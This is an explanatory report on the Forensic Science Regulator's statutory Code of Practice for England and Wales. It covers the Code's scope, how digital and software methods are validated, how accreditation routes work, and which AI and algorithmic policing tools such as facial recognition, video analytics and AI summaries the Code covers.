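# The Forensic Science Regulator's Code of Practice and its standards for digital and algorithmic evidence

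## What the Code is and whom it binds

The Forensic Science Regulator is the public official who sets quality standards for forensic science in criminal cases in England and Wales, through a statutory Code of Practice. The Code binds police forces, commercial laboratories and experts who work alone, and covers data from phones, computers and cameras as well as blood and fingerprints.

The case for a binding code is that a laboratory's faulty method casts doubt on every case that relied on it, whereas a scientist who mislabels one sample may spoil only one case. The current text of the Code, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), states that a single flawed technique could mean reviewing hundreds or even thousands of results. Software carries a similar risk, since a fault in one release of a phone-extraction tool can recur on every machine that runs it.

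The Regulator requires each organisation that does forensic work to run a quality management system. The system must include valid methods, staff whose competence the organisation has tested, documented procedures with internal audits, leaders who provide the resources, and a way of improving over time.

### From a post without powers to a binding code

The post of Forensic Science Regulator dates from 2007, and for about fifteen years its holder could publish standards but had no statutory power to enforce them. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 made the Regulator a legal entity, imposed a duty to prepare a Code, and granted powers to investigate and act against work that creates a substantial risk to an investigation or to the course of justice. The provisions establishing the new office took effect on 25 July 2022. The Forensic Science Regulator (2022) reported in a newsletter of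 that date that a draft Code was nearly ready for consultation. Gary Pugh held the post before and after the change.

Version 1 came out in March 2023 and took effect on 2 October 2023. The policing minister, Dame Diana Johnson, later told MPs that it was the first statutory code of its kind in the world (Hansard, *Draft Forensic Science Regulator Draft Code of Practice 2025 (Version 2)*, 2025). Because nobody had produced such a code before, Pugh expected from the start to need a second version soon.

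Before a new version of the Code takes effect, the Regulator must consult, the Secretary of State must approve the draft and lay it before Parliament, and both Houses must then approve it. The main consultation on version 2 ran from February to March 2024 and drew about 1,230 comments from 96 respondents, 64 of them in law enforcement, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Forensic Science Regulator Draft Code of Practice 2025* (2025). When the government called the 2024 election, the Regulator used the opportunity to consult further on fingerprint comparison and drug-driving analysis. The Secretary of State approved the draft on 3 March 2025, the Commons on 29 April and the Lords on 14 May. Version 2 replaced version 1 on 2 October 2025.

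In the Commons committee, the shadow minister welcomed the changes and remarked that neither she nor the minister knew the daily work of forensic providers at first hand. Parliament gives the Code its authority, but the technical content comes from the Regulator, the Regulator's specialist groups and the people who respond to consultations. Two thirds of the respondents to this consultation worked in law enforcement.

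Most of the changes in version 2 were small. The largest concerned crime scenes. Version 1 had led to separate inspections of all 149 sites that deploy crime scene investigators, whereas version 2 treats each police organisation as a whole. For digital work, the Home Office memorandum mentions new requirements on estimating a vehicle's speed from video. The Regulator also rearranged the text so that a future rule could require a unit to follow only some sections of the Code.

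Marc Bailey succeeded Pugh as Regulator in 2025. Version 2 of the Code remains in force while version 3 is being prepared. In July 2026 Bailey's office opened a consultation on four documents that would add a new regulated activity to version 3 (Forensic Science Regulator, *Regulation of drug testing devices*, 2026). In *Regulator's notification 02-2026*, Bailey (2026) set a closing date of 25 September and asked how long units would need to adapt, but gave no date for version 3.

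In December 2025 the Forensic Science Regulator (2025) drew attention to a Home Office proposal for a single body to oversee police use of biometrics and facial recognition. That body would probably also take over the Regulator's existing role.

### How the Code is built

Part A sets out the general requirements, mostly on governance: who is accountable for the work, how a unit deals with errors and complaints, and what it must report to the Regulator. Part B sets out the technical requirements, including the rules on validation, which is the process of providing objective evidence that a method is fit for its purpose. Part C is a short list of standards of conduct for individuals, beginning with an overriding duty to the court. Part D defines each forensic science activity (FSA). D1 lists the activities to which the Code applies, D2 lists those to which it does not yet apply, and D3 adds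 requirements for particular fields, including digital forensics. Part E contains the legal scope, references and glossary.

In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation based on accepted practice in the profession. Under the digital forensics section, for example, a unit *shall* assess the risk of any proposed change to a method, even a software patch, and *should* use a formal technique to do so.

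The Regulator issues guidance under section 9 of the Act, but this guidance is not part of the Code. A unit does not break the Code just by ignoring guidance, but it must be able to show how it met the Code's requirements by other means. One example of this guidance is the Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of Compliance and Non-Compliance with the Code of Practice version 2* (2026), which covers the statements practitioners put in their reports.

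Section 9 also lets the Regulator suspend a compliance requirement, including a requirement for accreditation, and later reinstate it, by issuing a notice. Bailey used this power in June 2026. The text of Version 2 that Parliament approved requires units examining crime scenes to be accredited by 6 April 2027, but the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 01-2026* (2026) suspended that requirement. UKAS's *Forensic Science Regulator Code of Practice Version 2* (2026) explains that units now work through milestones instead, the first of which is due on the same date and subject to a "readiness review".

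### An officer, a phone and the people who answer for both

Under the Code, a police officer who uses a kiosk to copy data from a suspect's phone is doing forensic science, though the officer may not think of it that way. A kiosk is a locked-down, centrally configured tool that frontline staff use to copy data from devices. The copying falls within DIG 100, the forensic science activity (FSA) for capturing, processing and analysing data from digital storage devices. Anyone directly involved in carrying out an FSA is a *practitioner*, whatever their job title.

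The *forensic unit* is the legal entity, or the part of one, that performs any part of an FSA. In the officer's case, it could be the police force or a department within it. A self-employed expert is also a forensic unit. Doing part of an activity counts as doing the activity, so the Code still binds a force whose officers do only the first step and send the rest to a laboratory.

Every unit needs a *Senior Accountable Individual* (SAI), who answers for its compliance and for the risks in its regulated work. In a unit of two or more practitioners, the SAI must be a senior manager at the level of director, partner or chief officer, with authority to move resources when quality slips. A sole practitioner is their own SAI. The unit must give the Regulator the SAI's name and contact details and report any change within 30 days. The Regulator then has a named person with the authority to act if,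 for example, the officer's kiosk is found to have garbled dates in a hundred cases.

*Accreditation* is formal recognition that a unit is competent to do specified work. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the only national body that grants it. For most digital work, UKAS assesses units against the Code and ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Each unit has a schedule of accreditation listing the work that UKAS has assessed. A force whose schedule covers only copying data from phones cannot rely on it when an analyst gives an opinion on who created a file. Units must also sign a waiver that lets UKAS pass relevant information to the Regulator. In December 2025, the Regulator reported that UKAS had moved 60 of the 63 organisations with version 1 of the Code on their schedules to version 2 after a desktop review.

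A police force may want the same kiosk in many stations, and assessing each one would be slow. The Code therefore lets a unit that is accredited for a method using a particular configured tool deploy duplicates that are not on its accreditation schedule. The SAI must notify the Regulator and oversee the scheme. The unit must have validated the tool, and it must control the tool's configuration centrally, authorise the officers who use it, and include each deployment in its internal audits. Work on these duplicates complies with the Code even if UKAS has never assessed them, but any report meant as evidence must disclose that the work is unaccredited.

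### Three levels of obligation

At the strictest level, which covers most regulated digital work, a unit must comply with all relevant sections of the Code and hold accreditation. The Regulator exempts a few tasks within regulated activities from accreditation but still applies the Code to them. These include giving an opinion on the effect of malware and enhancing an audio recording.

At the middle level, a named framework replaces accreditation. Suppose an officer exports footage from a shop's CCTV system with the manufacturer's export function and trims it to the relevant minutes. The officer's force may follow the National Police Chiefs' Council's Framework for Video Based Evidence, a set of practices and training levels for handling video. Part A of the Code and its specific requirements for video still apply, but Parts B and C do not. The SAI must approve the methods, and the force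 must keep records of its officers' competence. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this proportionate to the understood risks and accepts that many of the Code's controls will be absent or will not be assessed by an outside body. The Regulator can end the use of a framework that fails to control those risks.

This route is not available when the main purpose is further specialist analysis, such as comparing a face in the footage with a suspect's. That test depends on what people intend at the outset, and intentions change during an investigation. The whole case may end up depending on a clip that an officer exported for viewing. The unit must preserve the master copy so that a specialist can then start again from the original data.

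At the third level, the Code defines an activity but does not require accreditation or compliance. The Regulator lists these activities in D2 so that practitioners can prepare for later versions of the Code. The Regulator's statutory powers to investigate and enforce do not yet cover them. According to the Home Office, version 2 moved some activities out of compliance because there was not yet a suitable way to regulate them. Being listed in D2 therefore does not mean that an activity is low-risk. The list includes speaker comparison, in which an expert helps a court decide whether two recordings contain the same voice.

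The eight digital activities divide as follows.

| FSA | Activity | Does the Code apply? | Route to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIG 100 | Data capture, processing and analysis from digital storage devices | Yes | Accreditation, with the dispensation for duplicate kiosks |
| DIG 101 | Analysis of communications network data | No | None |
| DIG 102 | Digital network capture and analysis | No | None |
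| DIG 200 | Cell site analysis for geolocation | Yes | Accreditation |
| DIG 300 | Recovery and processing of CCTV footage | Yes | Accreditation, or the police chiefs' framework for listed tasks |
| DIG 301 | Specialist video recovery, processing and analysis | Yes | Accreditation |
| DIG 400 | Audio acquisition, conversion and processing | Yes | Accreditation, or the police chiefs' framework for listed tasks |
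| DIG 401 | Speech and audio analysis | No | None |

Whether the Code applies can depend on how the result is used, even when the records and software are the same. Phone companies' call records show which mast a handset used. An analyst who maps those records to guide detectives is doing DIG 101, which is outside the Code provided the map carries the heading "This forensic information is not intended as evidence". If the prosecution wants to put the map before a jury, the work becomes DIG 200 and the full requirements apply. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to prevent wrongful convictions, but it leaves the earlier decisions that such maps shape, such as whom to arrest, without the same assurance.

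### England and Wales, and criminal cases

The Code applies only to forensic science activities (FSAs) carried out in England and Wales. Section 11 of the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 defines an FSA as an activity relating to the application of scientific methods either to detect or investigate crime in England and Wales, or to prepare, analyse or present evidence for criminal proceedings there. If a laboratory in Edinburgh copies a phone and an analyst in Leeds interprets the data for an English trial, the Code governs only the analyst's work. The crime can have happened anywhere, so long as the proceedings are in England and Wales.

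In England and Wales, the Code covers work for the 43 territorial police forces and for bodies such as the National Crime Agency and the Serious Fraud Office. Defence work is covered on the same terms, so an expert who re-examines a phone for a defendant's solicitor counts as a practitioner, as does the officer who first copied it. Specialists from outside the forensic profession, such as a manufacturer's engineer whom a court needs once, do not need accreditation, but they must still use validated methods and show that they are competent in them.

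The Code does not cover civil and family cases or investigations within the military justice system, although the Secretary of State can add further purposes by regulation. Work done for some other reason does not become a forensic science activity (FSA) just because a criminal court later considers it. For example, an employer's IT staff who copy a laptop for a disciplinary inquiry are not practitioners. If the police then commission an expert to analyse that copy, the expert is a practitioner and the Code applies from then on.

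## How digital methods and software must be validated

Before a unit relies on data copied from a phone, it has to show that its copying method works. Section 24 of the Forensic Science Regulator's Code sets out the procedure. The unit validates a *method*, which means the whole sequence of operations, including the software, the hardware and the practitioner's actions. Those actions matter because a practitioner can get misleading results by using a sound tool badly, and can sometimes make up for a weak tool with a simple manual check.

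The Forensic Science Regulator's *Method validation in digital forensics (accessible)*, last updated in July 2024, gives further guidance. The Regulator wrote it for the older, non-statutory codes, and the standard prevails wherever the guidance seems to require less.

### A phone-extraction tool, step by step

The Regulator warns in the Code that a patch could lead to "a plausible but incorrect date stamp". Suppose a police force's digital unit wants to move to a new release of its phone-extraction tool. The phones store message times in Coordinated Universal Time, and the tool converts them to UK time. Nobody has noticed that the new release leaves out the extra hour for British Summer Time, so a message sent at 23:40 in July appears as 22:40. If someone was attacked at 23:00, the message would appear to have been sent before the attack instead of after it.

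The unit decides that the release could affect its results, so it must revalidate the method. It begins with the *end user requirements*. The end users include investigators, prosecutors and the courts as well as the practitioners who run the tool. Each requirement should be a single testable statement of what the method will do, written in language a non-specialist can follow and labelled essential or desirable. One requirement might be "The method will report the UK local time at which each message was sent (essential)." The requirements need not cover functions of the tool that the unit will never use.

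The wording of a requirement determines how much testing it needs. The Regulator's guidance compares two searches for pictures. A unit can easily specify and test a search for JPEG files by their file extension. A requirement to find every photograph on a device, including partly overwritten ones, could need a great deal of testing, and the unit would probably still have to list the file types it expects to find.

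The unit next turns the requirements into a technical *specification*. For the phone tool, this lists which handsets, operating systems and messaging apps the method covers and which it does not, and how close a reported time must be to the true time.

In the risk assessment, the unit works out how an error would affect a case and whether anyone would notice it. The guidance divides misleading results into incomplete, inaccurate and misinterpreted ones, and the Regulator expects incompleteness to be the most common. Investigators may be content to miss some data, but the missing data could clear the suspect. A practitioner reading the output has no reason to doubt a wrong timestamp, so the unit decides to test the time conversion directly. It then reviews the requirements and the specification to make sure that the specification leaves out nothing essential.

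The unit must set the *acceptance criteria* before the experiments start. Here it requires every reported time to fall within one second of the true time. In the guidance, the Regulator advises against criteria that demand 100% success, except on data designed for the test. This unit can demand 100% success because it will make the data itself.

The test plan requires *ground truth data*, material for which the unit already knows the right answer. Staff send messages from several handsets at recorded times in summer and winter, using different apps and some unusual character sets. Someone who knows the field and did not develop the method should sign off the plan. The first tests must use simulated material. Later tests can use real casework material where possible, but the unit needs permission from whoever is responsible for that material and must tell the SAI.

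When the unit runs the tests, the timestamps on the winter messages are correct, but those on the summer messages are an hour early. An independent evaluator then compares the results with the criteria. The evaluator can be an employee of the unit but must have had no part in developing the method or conducting the validation. The method fails because the one-hour error exceeds the one-second limit set in the criteria.

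If the method had passed, the unit would have written a report detailed enough for other competent people to repeat the tests. It would have to keep that report for 30 years after it last used the method, since an appeal may depend on it long after the trial. A short statement, ideally in plain language and no longer than two sides of A4, would set out the method's strengths, weaknesses and limitations. The SAI or a delegate would then approve the method for a defined scope. The last step is an implementation plan covering training, monitoring, and how the unit will deal with bugs and patches. If the plan includes a pilot on live cases, the unit must tell whoever commissioned the work that the method is being piloted, and say so in any reports.

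### Why a repaired method has still failed

The Regulator does not allow the unit simply to write a short script that adds an hour to every summer message, run the tests again and record a pass. Changing a method during validation invalidates the validation, because the earlier results came from a different method. The unit must either abandon the method, or amend it and then evaluate and repeat the study. The evaluation may show that some of the earlier results still stand. For example, the script may not affect tests of whether the tool recovers photographs.

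Reusing the same test messages is also risky. Suppose every app in the test set stores times in Coordinated Universal Time. The script corrects them all, and the second run shows no errors. But another app may store times that already include the summer hour, and the script would make those an hour late. The unit has fitted its repair to the test set, which contains no such app and so cannot reveal the error. The Code does not ban reuse outright, but a unit should consider whether reuse would optimise the method to the sample. For this script, it would be sensible to build a new set with apps that the first one lacked.

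These rules are fairly recent. *Forensic Science Regulator Statutory Code of Practice (‘the Code’) Validation Gap Analysis* (Kotecha, 2023), published by the Forensic Capability Network (FCN), which supports police forensic practitioners, compared version 1 with the last non-statutory code. It found that the older code called only for a clear boundary between development and validation. Version 1 added the duty to declare a failure and the warning about reused data. In version 1, the duty to declare a failure applied to "significant unexpected outcomes", whereas version 2 ties failure to the acceptance criteria, which makes it harder for a unit to excuse a bad result as partly expected.

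If a method fails a test, the digital guidance allows the unit to reconsider with its end users whether the failed capability was essential. That may be reasonable for a minor feature, but it also lets a unit change its requirements after seeing the result. Section 24 of the Code does not include this option, and the Code takes precedence over the guidance.

### What a clean set of tests can prove

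Suppose the unit drops the script, waits for the supplier's corrected release and tests 300 messages without finding an error. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. At that limit, about 200 messages on a phone with 20,000 could still have wrong times. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the unit would need about 3,000 correct results with no errors.

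This figure is an illustration, not a threshold in the Code. Under the guidance, the unit should run as many tests as it needs to demonstrate fitness for purpose, with no fixed number.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real cases. Three hundred messages sent from one handset in January would be closer to one test than to 300, because the summer-time fault would affect none of them. For software, the choice of test conditions often matters more than the number of tests, because a fault tends to occur only when its trigger is present, and then every time.

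### Verifying someone else's validation

Few units develop their own methods from scratch. When a supplier or another force has already tested a method, a unit can *verify* it instead of validating it anew, by confirming that the existing evidence shows the method is fit for the unit's own purpose. The unit still needs its own end user requirements, risk assessment and acceptance criteria to check that evidence against. If another force tested the phone tool only on Android handsets, its data cannot support using the tool on iPhones, so the unit must do that testing itself.

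Under the guidance, the unit that uses the method must issue its own statement of completion, and cannot substitute a supplier's certificate or any other third party's statement. The detailed tool tests published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology can help a unit greatly, but they do not replace validation.

The amount of practical work left to do depends on the quality of the validation data borrowed from elsewhere. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Statutory consultation on the Code of Practice version 2* (2025) explains that verification may need no further practical work. Digital units may benefit less from this, because the digital section of the Code still requires a documented demonstration that an adopted method performs acceptably and works when its intended users apply it.

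### Why an extraction counts as a measurement

The Code has separate validation rules for *measurement-based* and *interpretive* methods. The result of an interpretive method, such as handwriting comparison, depends on a practitioner's judgement, so the forensic unit concentrates on whether its practitioners reach consistent and correct answers. It can have a second practitioner repeat the work without knowing the first result, enter its practitioners in exercises with other laboratories, or set regular in-house tests. The tests should include ground truth data, for which the correct answer is already known.

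For a measurement-based method, the unit examines the performance of the procedure itself, including its accuracy, its uncertainty and how much it can recover. The Regulator classifies most digital methods as measurement-based, even those that take no direct measurement, such as extracting files with an automated tool. The fit is a little awkward because the list of things to consider, which includes the smallest detectable quantity of a substance, was plainly written with chemistry in mind. But the classification is useful because it requires a unit to show that the output of a phone extraction matches what was on the phone, rather than rely on the experience of the person who ran it.

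The unit must also consider uncertainty. The guidance gives the example of the timestamp 03/03/2015 11:48:08, which is precise to the second but can still be inaccurate. The unit must report any remaining doubt in a way that does not mislead the reader.

### Software, versions and patches

Any software that affects results needs validation within the method that uses it, or verification of existing validation. This includes commercial products and scripts that practitioners write themselves. The Regulator treats general office software that does not directly contribute to results, such as Word and Excel, as suitable without further testing. However, the unit must systematically check any spreadsheet calculation that is not part of a validated electronic process.

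Some tools are hard to validate this way. Makers of CCTV systems often supply their own replay software, and a unit has no access to the code and may have no practical way to test it fully. The Regulator lets units initially treat these players as reliable for viewing. For further analysis, it is good practice to compare the output with that of a second player, because a faulty player may show no obvious sign of a fault.

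A validation covers one specific configuration. The unit must keep a record of the software on its critical systems, allow only specified versions to run, and check periodically that nobody, including a visiting service engineer, has made an unauthorised change. Sometimes the right version is an old one, because an older device needs it or because the unit has validated only that version.

The Code requires a risk assessment before any change, and the assessment must cover the whole method. One tool often feeds another, so a patch to the first can corrupt the output of the second. The Regulator also gives the example of a firmware update that lets a tool write to evidence it should only read. A minor change may need only an assessment, a check against the original validation, and authorisation. If the change could influence results, the unit must revalidate.

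This relies heavily on the initial assessment. If the supplier had described the faulty phone release as "improved display of dates", a busy unit might have classed it as cosmetic. It would be safer to keep a standard set of test phones and run every release against them, regardless of the release notes. The guidance warns that even a bug fix can have unintended consequences.

Patch control can also conflict with computer security. The Code requires units to promptly install critical and high-severity security patches on internet-enabled systems, but each patch could undermine a validated method. If a unit cannot install a patch promptly, it must use other protections, such as separating the machine from other networks. Keeping extraction machines off the internet gives the unit time to test patches.

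An outside company that only unlocks a phone or recovers its passcode must comply with Part A of the Code but is exempt from the technical requirements. The unit that hires the company should assess how the process could fail, but may do so without knowing how the company unlocks the phone or recovers the passcode.

### Kiosks

A frontline officer who copies a phone at a kiosk is less likely than a specialist to notice an odd result. The guidance therefore treats the absence of an expert as a risk in itself. It calls for kiosk tools to be validated for use by non-specialists, with validation covering the tools' operating limits and error rates.

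A unit may use unaccredited duplicate kiosks only if its accreditation covers the same type of deployment, mobile or static, and officers have a controlled written procedure. Officers must also know the tool's limitations and its *false negatives*, the data on a phone that the tool fails to report. The unit must handle faulty work from a kiosk under the same procedure as any other non-conforming work. Read literally, version 2 also requires a review of the validation for each place where the unit installs a kiosk. The version 1 wording that Kotecha reproduces appears to have exempted these deployments.

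Central control stops an officer from changing a setting at the station, but it could also spread the summer-time fault to every station overnight. A force that tests a release on one kiosk before distributing it would avoid this.

### The validation library and commercial secrets

Each unit must keep a *validation library* for its methods. This contains the specification, risk assessment, plan, report, record of approval and final statement, along with any scientific papers the unit relied on. A defence expert who doubts the time recorded for a message could use the library to check which software release the unit tested and whether the tests included dates in British Summer Time.

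The unit should prepare these documents knowing that it may have to disclose them in criminal proceedings. A supplier's "commercial-in-confidence" marking on its test data does not override the disclosure duties in the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that a refusal to disclose may prevent a method from being used. The unit could then lose a tool it has paid for, so it should settle disclosure with the supplier before purchase.

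A library does not have to include source code, so it can show that a tool gave the right answers in the unit's tests without showing how the tool produced them.

Digital Forensics Magazine's *Forensic Science Regulator Statutory Code of Practice, Version 2 (May 2025)* (2025), a briefing for practitioners, suggests that a unit might restrict a tool from a secretive supplier to intelligence work. The unit would still need to test the tool, because the Forensic Science Regulator expects units to validate every routine method before live use, whether for intelligence or evidence (*Forensic science providers*, general guidance on validation).

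### The burden on digital units

Practitioners complain that validation takes too long and that the software changes before they have finished. When FCN announced a template to ease the work, Simon Cullen, its lead scientist for digital forensics, called validation "a complex and onerous task" and said that rapid change made regular revalidation necessary (FCN, 2023). The template comes with common requirements already filled in, which a force can adapt. In separate advice, FCN tells forces to finish validation at least six months before an accreditation assessment so that they have time to train staff and show three months of steady use, though a phone tool may well have changed again by then.

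Digital activities drew 296 comments in the main consultation on version 2, more than any other group of activities, although the Forensic Science Regulator does not record how many concerned validation. The Regulator responded mainly by separating verification from validation more clearly, so that units could rely on existing data. It also deleted a sentence that readers could have taken as a requirement to validate equipment in isolation from the method. The Regulator stated the aim of reducing duplicated work in relation to crime scenes, but the amended text also applies to digital units.

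The Regulator acknowledged that good test data can be hard to make. For example, to check a method for reading a car's airbag module after a collision, a unit needs data from collisions whose details it already knows. The Regulator is considering a separate activity for vehicle computer systems.

These replies help most where someone has already produced sound data and will share it. The Code only encourages outside developers to test their tools in a comparable way and release the results. It places the duty to validate on the forensic unit, which may have little power over a large supplier. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 8 July 2025* (2025) record that members proposed procurement standards, validation data from vendors and new models of verification for fast-changing tools. Procurement standards look the most promising of the three, because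 police forces buying together could make test data a condition of sale.

In the Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 2 February 2026* (2026), a member expressed concern that suppliers were still offering police large volumes of new technology without sufficient testing. The group was told to assume that any proposed changes to the Code would have to be ready by the end of 2026 if the Regulator chose to issue a new one in 2027.

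## Which AI and algorithmic policing tools the Code covers

Suppliers now offer the police many products that use AI, but the Code has no separate category for them. Whether the Code applies depends on what someone does with a tool. An analyst who searches seized footage for a red van and reports the result for a trial is doing regulated work, whether the software uses a neural network or a simple colour filter. The Code does not regulate a detective's reading of messages copied from a suspect's phone.

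The Code covers AI tools through broader rules, which require validation of any software that affects results and any script that manipulates data in a database from which practitioners draw inferences. The terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" do not appear in the Code's general requirements or its rules on validation, data and equipment, and its list of abbreviations has no entry for AI. The word "algorithm" appears once in those sections, where the Forensic Science Regulator requires units to keep a record of the databases they use to support the validation of search algorithms.

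| Tool or task | Does the Code apply? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison of faces | Yes | Specialist video analysis (DIG 301) |
| Video analytics | Yes | Clause 98.9.11 |
| Deepfake analysis | Yes, but without accreditation | Exemption from accreditation |
| DNA-mixture software | Yes, by inference | Human DNA analysis (BIO 202) and clause 28.1.2 on software |
| Live and retrospective facial recognition searches | No | Clauses 72.5.1d and 73.5.1d |
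| Number-plate recognition | No | Excluded from the regulated activities |
| Routine transcription | No | Excluded from the regulated activities |
| Investigators' review of extracted content | No | Clause 70.4.1 |

### Faces, fakes and DNA mixtures

A facial comparison expert examines two images feature by feature and gives an opinion on whether they show the same person. This is an interpretive method, so the unit must test its experts on pairs of images with known answers. When an opinion rests on experience rather than on direct objective data, the Code also requires a second practitioner to check it blind, without seeing the first conclusion.

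A deepfake is a recording or image made or altered with AI. A unit that analyses one must follow the Code but does not need accreditation, so the court depends more on the unit's own validation. Staff can easily make good test data by generating fakes and mixing them with genuine recordings, but the data go out of date quickly. A detector that works on fakes from last year's generators may miss those from this year's, and it may wrongly flag a genuine video that a messaging app has compressed. A sensible unit would add new generators and ordinary compressed files to its test set before relying on an old validation.

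DNA-mixture software analyses samples that contain DNA from several people. It typically calculates how much more probable the laboratory's results would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if someone else had. Human DNA analysis is a regulated activity and the software directly affects the result, so the unit must validate the software. This requirement applies whether the software uses a statistical model that people specified, as many of these programs do, or one trained on examples.

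### What an alert from video analytics is worth

Video analytics software searches footage for particular objects, people or events. Its *detection probability* is the share of relevant clips it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of irrelevant clips it flags.

Suppose police seize 10,000 clips, of which 20 show the van they are looking for. The software has a detection probability of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It finds 19 of the 20 relevant clips, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,980, which makes about 100 false alerts. Only about 16% of the alerts are correct, despite the high detection probability and low false alarm rate.

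The proportion of alerts that are correct depends on how often the target appears in the footage. If 2,000 of the 10,000 clips showed the van, the same software would produce 1,900 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 96% of its alerts would be correct. A supplier who advertises such a high figure may have tested the product on footage in which the target appeared unusually often.

A unit can usually reduce false alarms by making the software more selective, but the software will then miss more relevant clips. In the first example, a stricter setting might produce only 10 false alerts but find 14 of the 20 relevant clips. If an officer will watch every flagged clip, checking 100 false alerts might take an afternoon, whereas one of the six missing clips might show the van somewhere else at the time of the crime. The better setting therefore depends on how the unit will use the results. The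 unit should establish this with investigators and prosecutors when it writes its end user requirements.

For tests with a yes-or-no result, the Forensic Science Regulator refers units to international guidance under which they may need to estimate the probability of false positives and false negatives. Those estimates require enough positive and negative examples. If only 20 of 10,000 test clips are relevant and the software finds 19 of them, the true detection probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Adding thousands more irrelevant clips would not narrow that range.

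### Validating a model that learned from examples

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The Code has no special procedure for validating such models, but its general rules have fairly clear consequences for them.

The unit needs test data that the developer did not use for training. A model can do well on familiar examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Using different files for training and testing may not be enough, because two clips from the same camera on the same afternoon are nearly the same example. A unit that buys a commercial product may also be unable to find out what data the model was trained on. The Code requires documentation of the origin and known limitations of databases used to draw inferences, but it is not clear that a supplier's training set counts as such a database.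 The unit's safest course is to record new footage itself.

The unit should also break the results down by image quality. Suppose it tests a vehicle detector on 1,000 clips that show a vehicle, 900 filmed by day and 100 by night. The software finds 882 of the daytime vehicles and 68 of the night-time ones. The overall detection probability is 95%, but at night it is 68%. If most of the unit's cases involve burglaries after dark, the overall figure would mislead a court. The unit could restrict the method to daytime footage or state the lower figure whenever it reports on a night-time clip.

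Updates to a learned model are harder to manage than updates to ordinary software. Retraining can change the model's response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for the update, so a unit would struggle to justify treating a new version as a minor change and should expect to rerun the full test set. A supplier that hosts the model on its own servers could replace it without the unit knowing. To keep the control over software versions that the Code requires, the unit could get the supplier to agree to keep the version fixed. The Code also recommends that contracts for cloud services confine the storage and processing of evidential data to UK data centres, which could rule out some hosted AI products.

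A model that never changes can still become less reliable, for example because shops have installed cameras with a different lens. The Code provides for a new validation study when quality control shows that an established method is changing over time. The unit would need to keep checking a learned model against recent footage to notice that it had become less reliable.

In *Using AI in forensic science*, his slides for a 2024 talk about AI in criminal proceedings, Gary Pugh, then Regulator, asked whether forensic AI can be validated at all, and how anyone would identify and reduce the risk of error. The answer probably depends on the task. A unit can validate a vehicle detector by comparing its output with known answers, even if nobody can explain how the model reaches that output. A tool that summarises conversations is much harder to validate because there is no single correct summary.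 The unit would have to narrow the requirement to something testable, such as "The summary will include every message that proposes a meeting", and accept that the validation covers nothing else.

Pugh also asked whether practitioners are in control, and whether expert opinion is becoming a joint product of human and artificial intelligence or even "entirely a product of AI". Having a person approve the output does not settle this, because an expert who sees the software's answer first may simply look for reasons to agree with it. A unit can test for that by giving its practitioners some wrong outputs and counting how many they correct. The Code does not prescribe this test, but it requires units to identify where interpreting a method's findings takes specialist skill. Practitioners must also be able to explain their reasoning to a lay person, which would be difficult for an expert who can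 only report that the model gave a high score.

### A facial recognition match that goes to an expert

The exclusions become harder to apply when a result moves from an investigation into a trial. Suppose a shop's camera records a robber, and the police run a retrospective search, which compares the image with custody photographs. The search produces a possible match with a man who has been arrested before, and the prosecution asks an expert to compare his face with the footage. The Code covers the expert's comparison but not the search, so the expert can comply with the Code even though nobody has validated the search to its standards.

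This matters because the search selects people who look like the robber. If the software wrongly matched one person in 100,000, a search of a million photographs would produce about ten wrong candidates, even if the robber's photograph were not in the database. All ten would closely resemble him, so the expert's task would be harder than with a suspect found through, for example, a fingerprint.

The expert therefore needs to know about the search to judge how much weight the resemblance deserves, but knowing about it beforehand could bias the comparison. Under the Code, if information could bias a stage of the work and the practitioner does not need it for that stage, the unit should withhold it until the stage is complete. The expert could compare the features first, record the findings, and only then learn how the police found the suspect.

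If the expert also cited the software's similarity score in support of the opinion, the rule on validating software would probably then apply, because the score would affect a regulated result. This is an inference from the general rules, as the Code does not spell it out for facial recognition.

### An AI summary of a suspect's messages

Suppose a digital unit copies 8,000 messages from a phone and passes them to a detective, who asks an AI tool for a summary. The summary includes the suspect's agreement to meet the others at a flat but leaves out the message the suspect sent an hour later, "Not coming, count me out."

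Copying the messages is regulated under DIG 100, but investigators' review of extracted content is not, and the detective's use of the tool probably counts as part of that review. If the digital unit had produced the summary and reported it as a finding, the work would look much more like the processing and analysis of data, which DIG 100 covers. The unit would then have had to validate the tool. Because a summary leaves out information by design, it would also matter that the Code calls for a unit, during validation, to assess any information lost when it captures or transforms data and to state how much loss is acceptable.

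Both readings are inferences, since the Code does not mention AI summaries in either place. If they are right, the Code would require validation when the digital unit uses the software but not when a detective uses it on the same messages, even though it could make the same mistake in both cases. The detective could still catch the error by reading the original messages, which the extraction preserves, but there are 8,000 of them, and the detective presumably used the tool to avoid that work.

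### What governs the excluded tools

Other law still applies to the excluded tools. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes the legal basis for facial recognition as a patchwork of common law powers, data protection, equality and human rights law, and police guidance. According to the consultation, someone in Croydon who wanted to understand the use of live facial recognition on their high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's policies.

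Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to approach anyone it flags. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, normally requires a superintendent to authorise each deployment in writing. In an emergency, force policy may allow an inspector to do so, but a superintendent must then decide whether it continues. When the consultation opened, ten forces had used live facial recognition, and two were using a mobile app that lets officers in the street check someone's face against custody images. Retrospective searches were far more common, with over 25,000 a month on the Police National Database alone.

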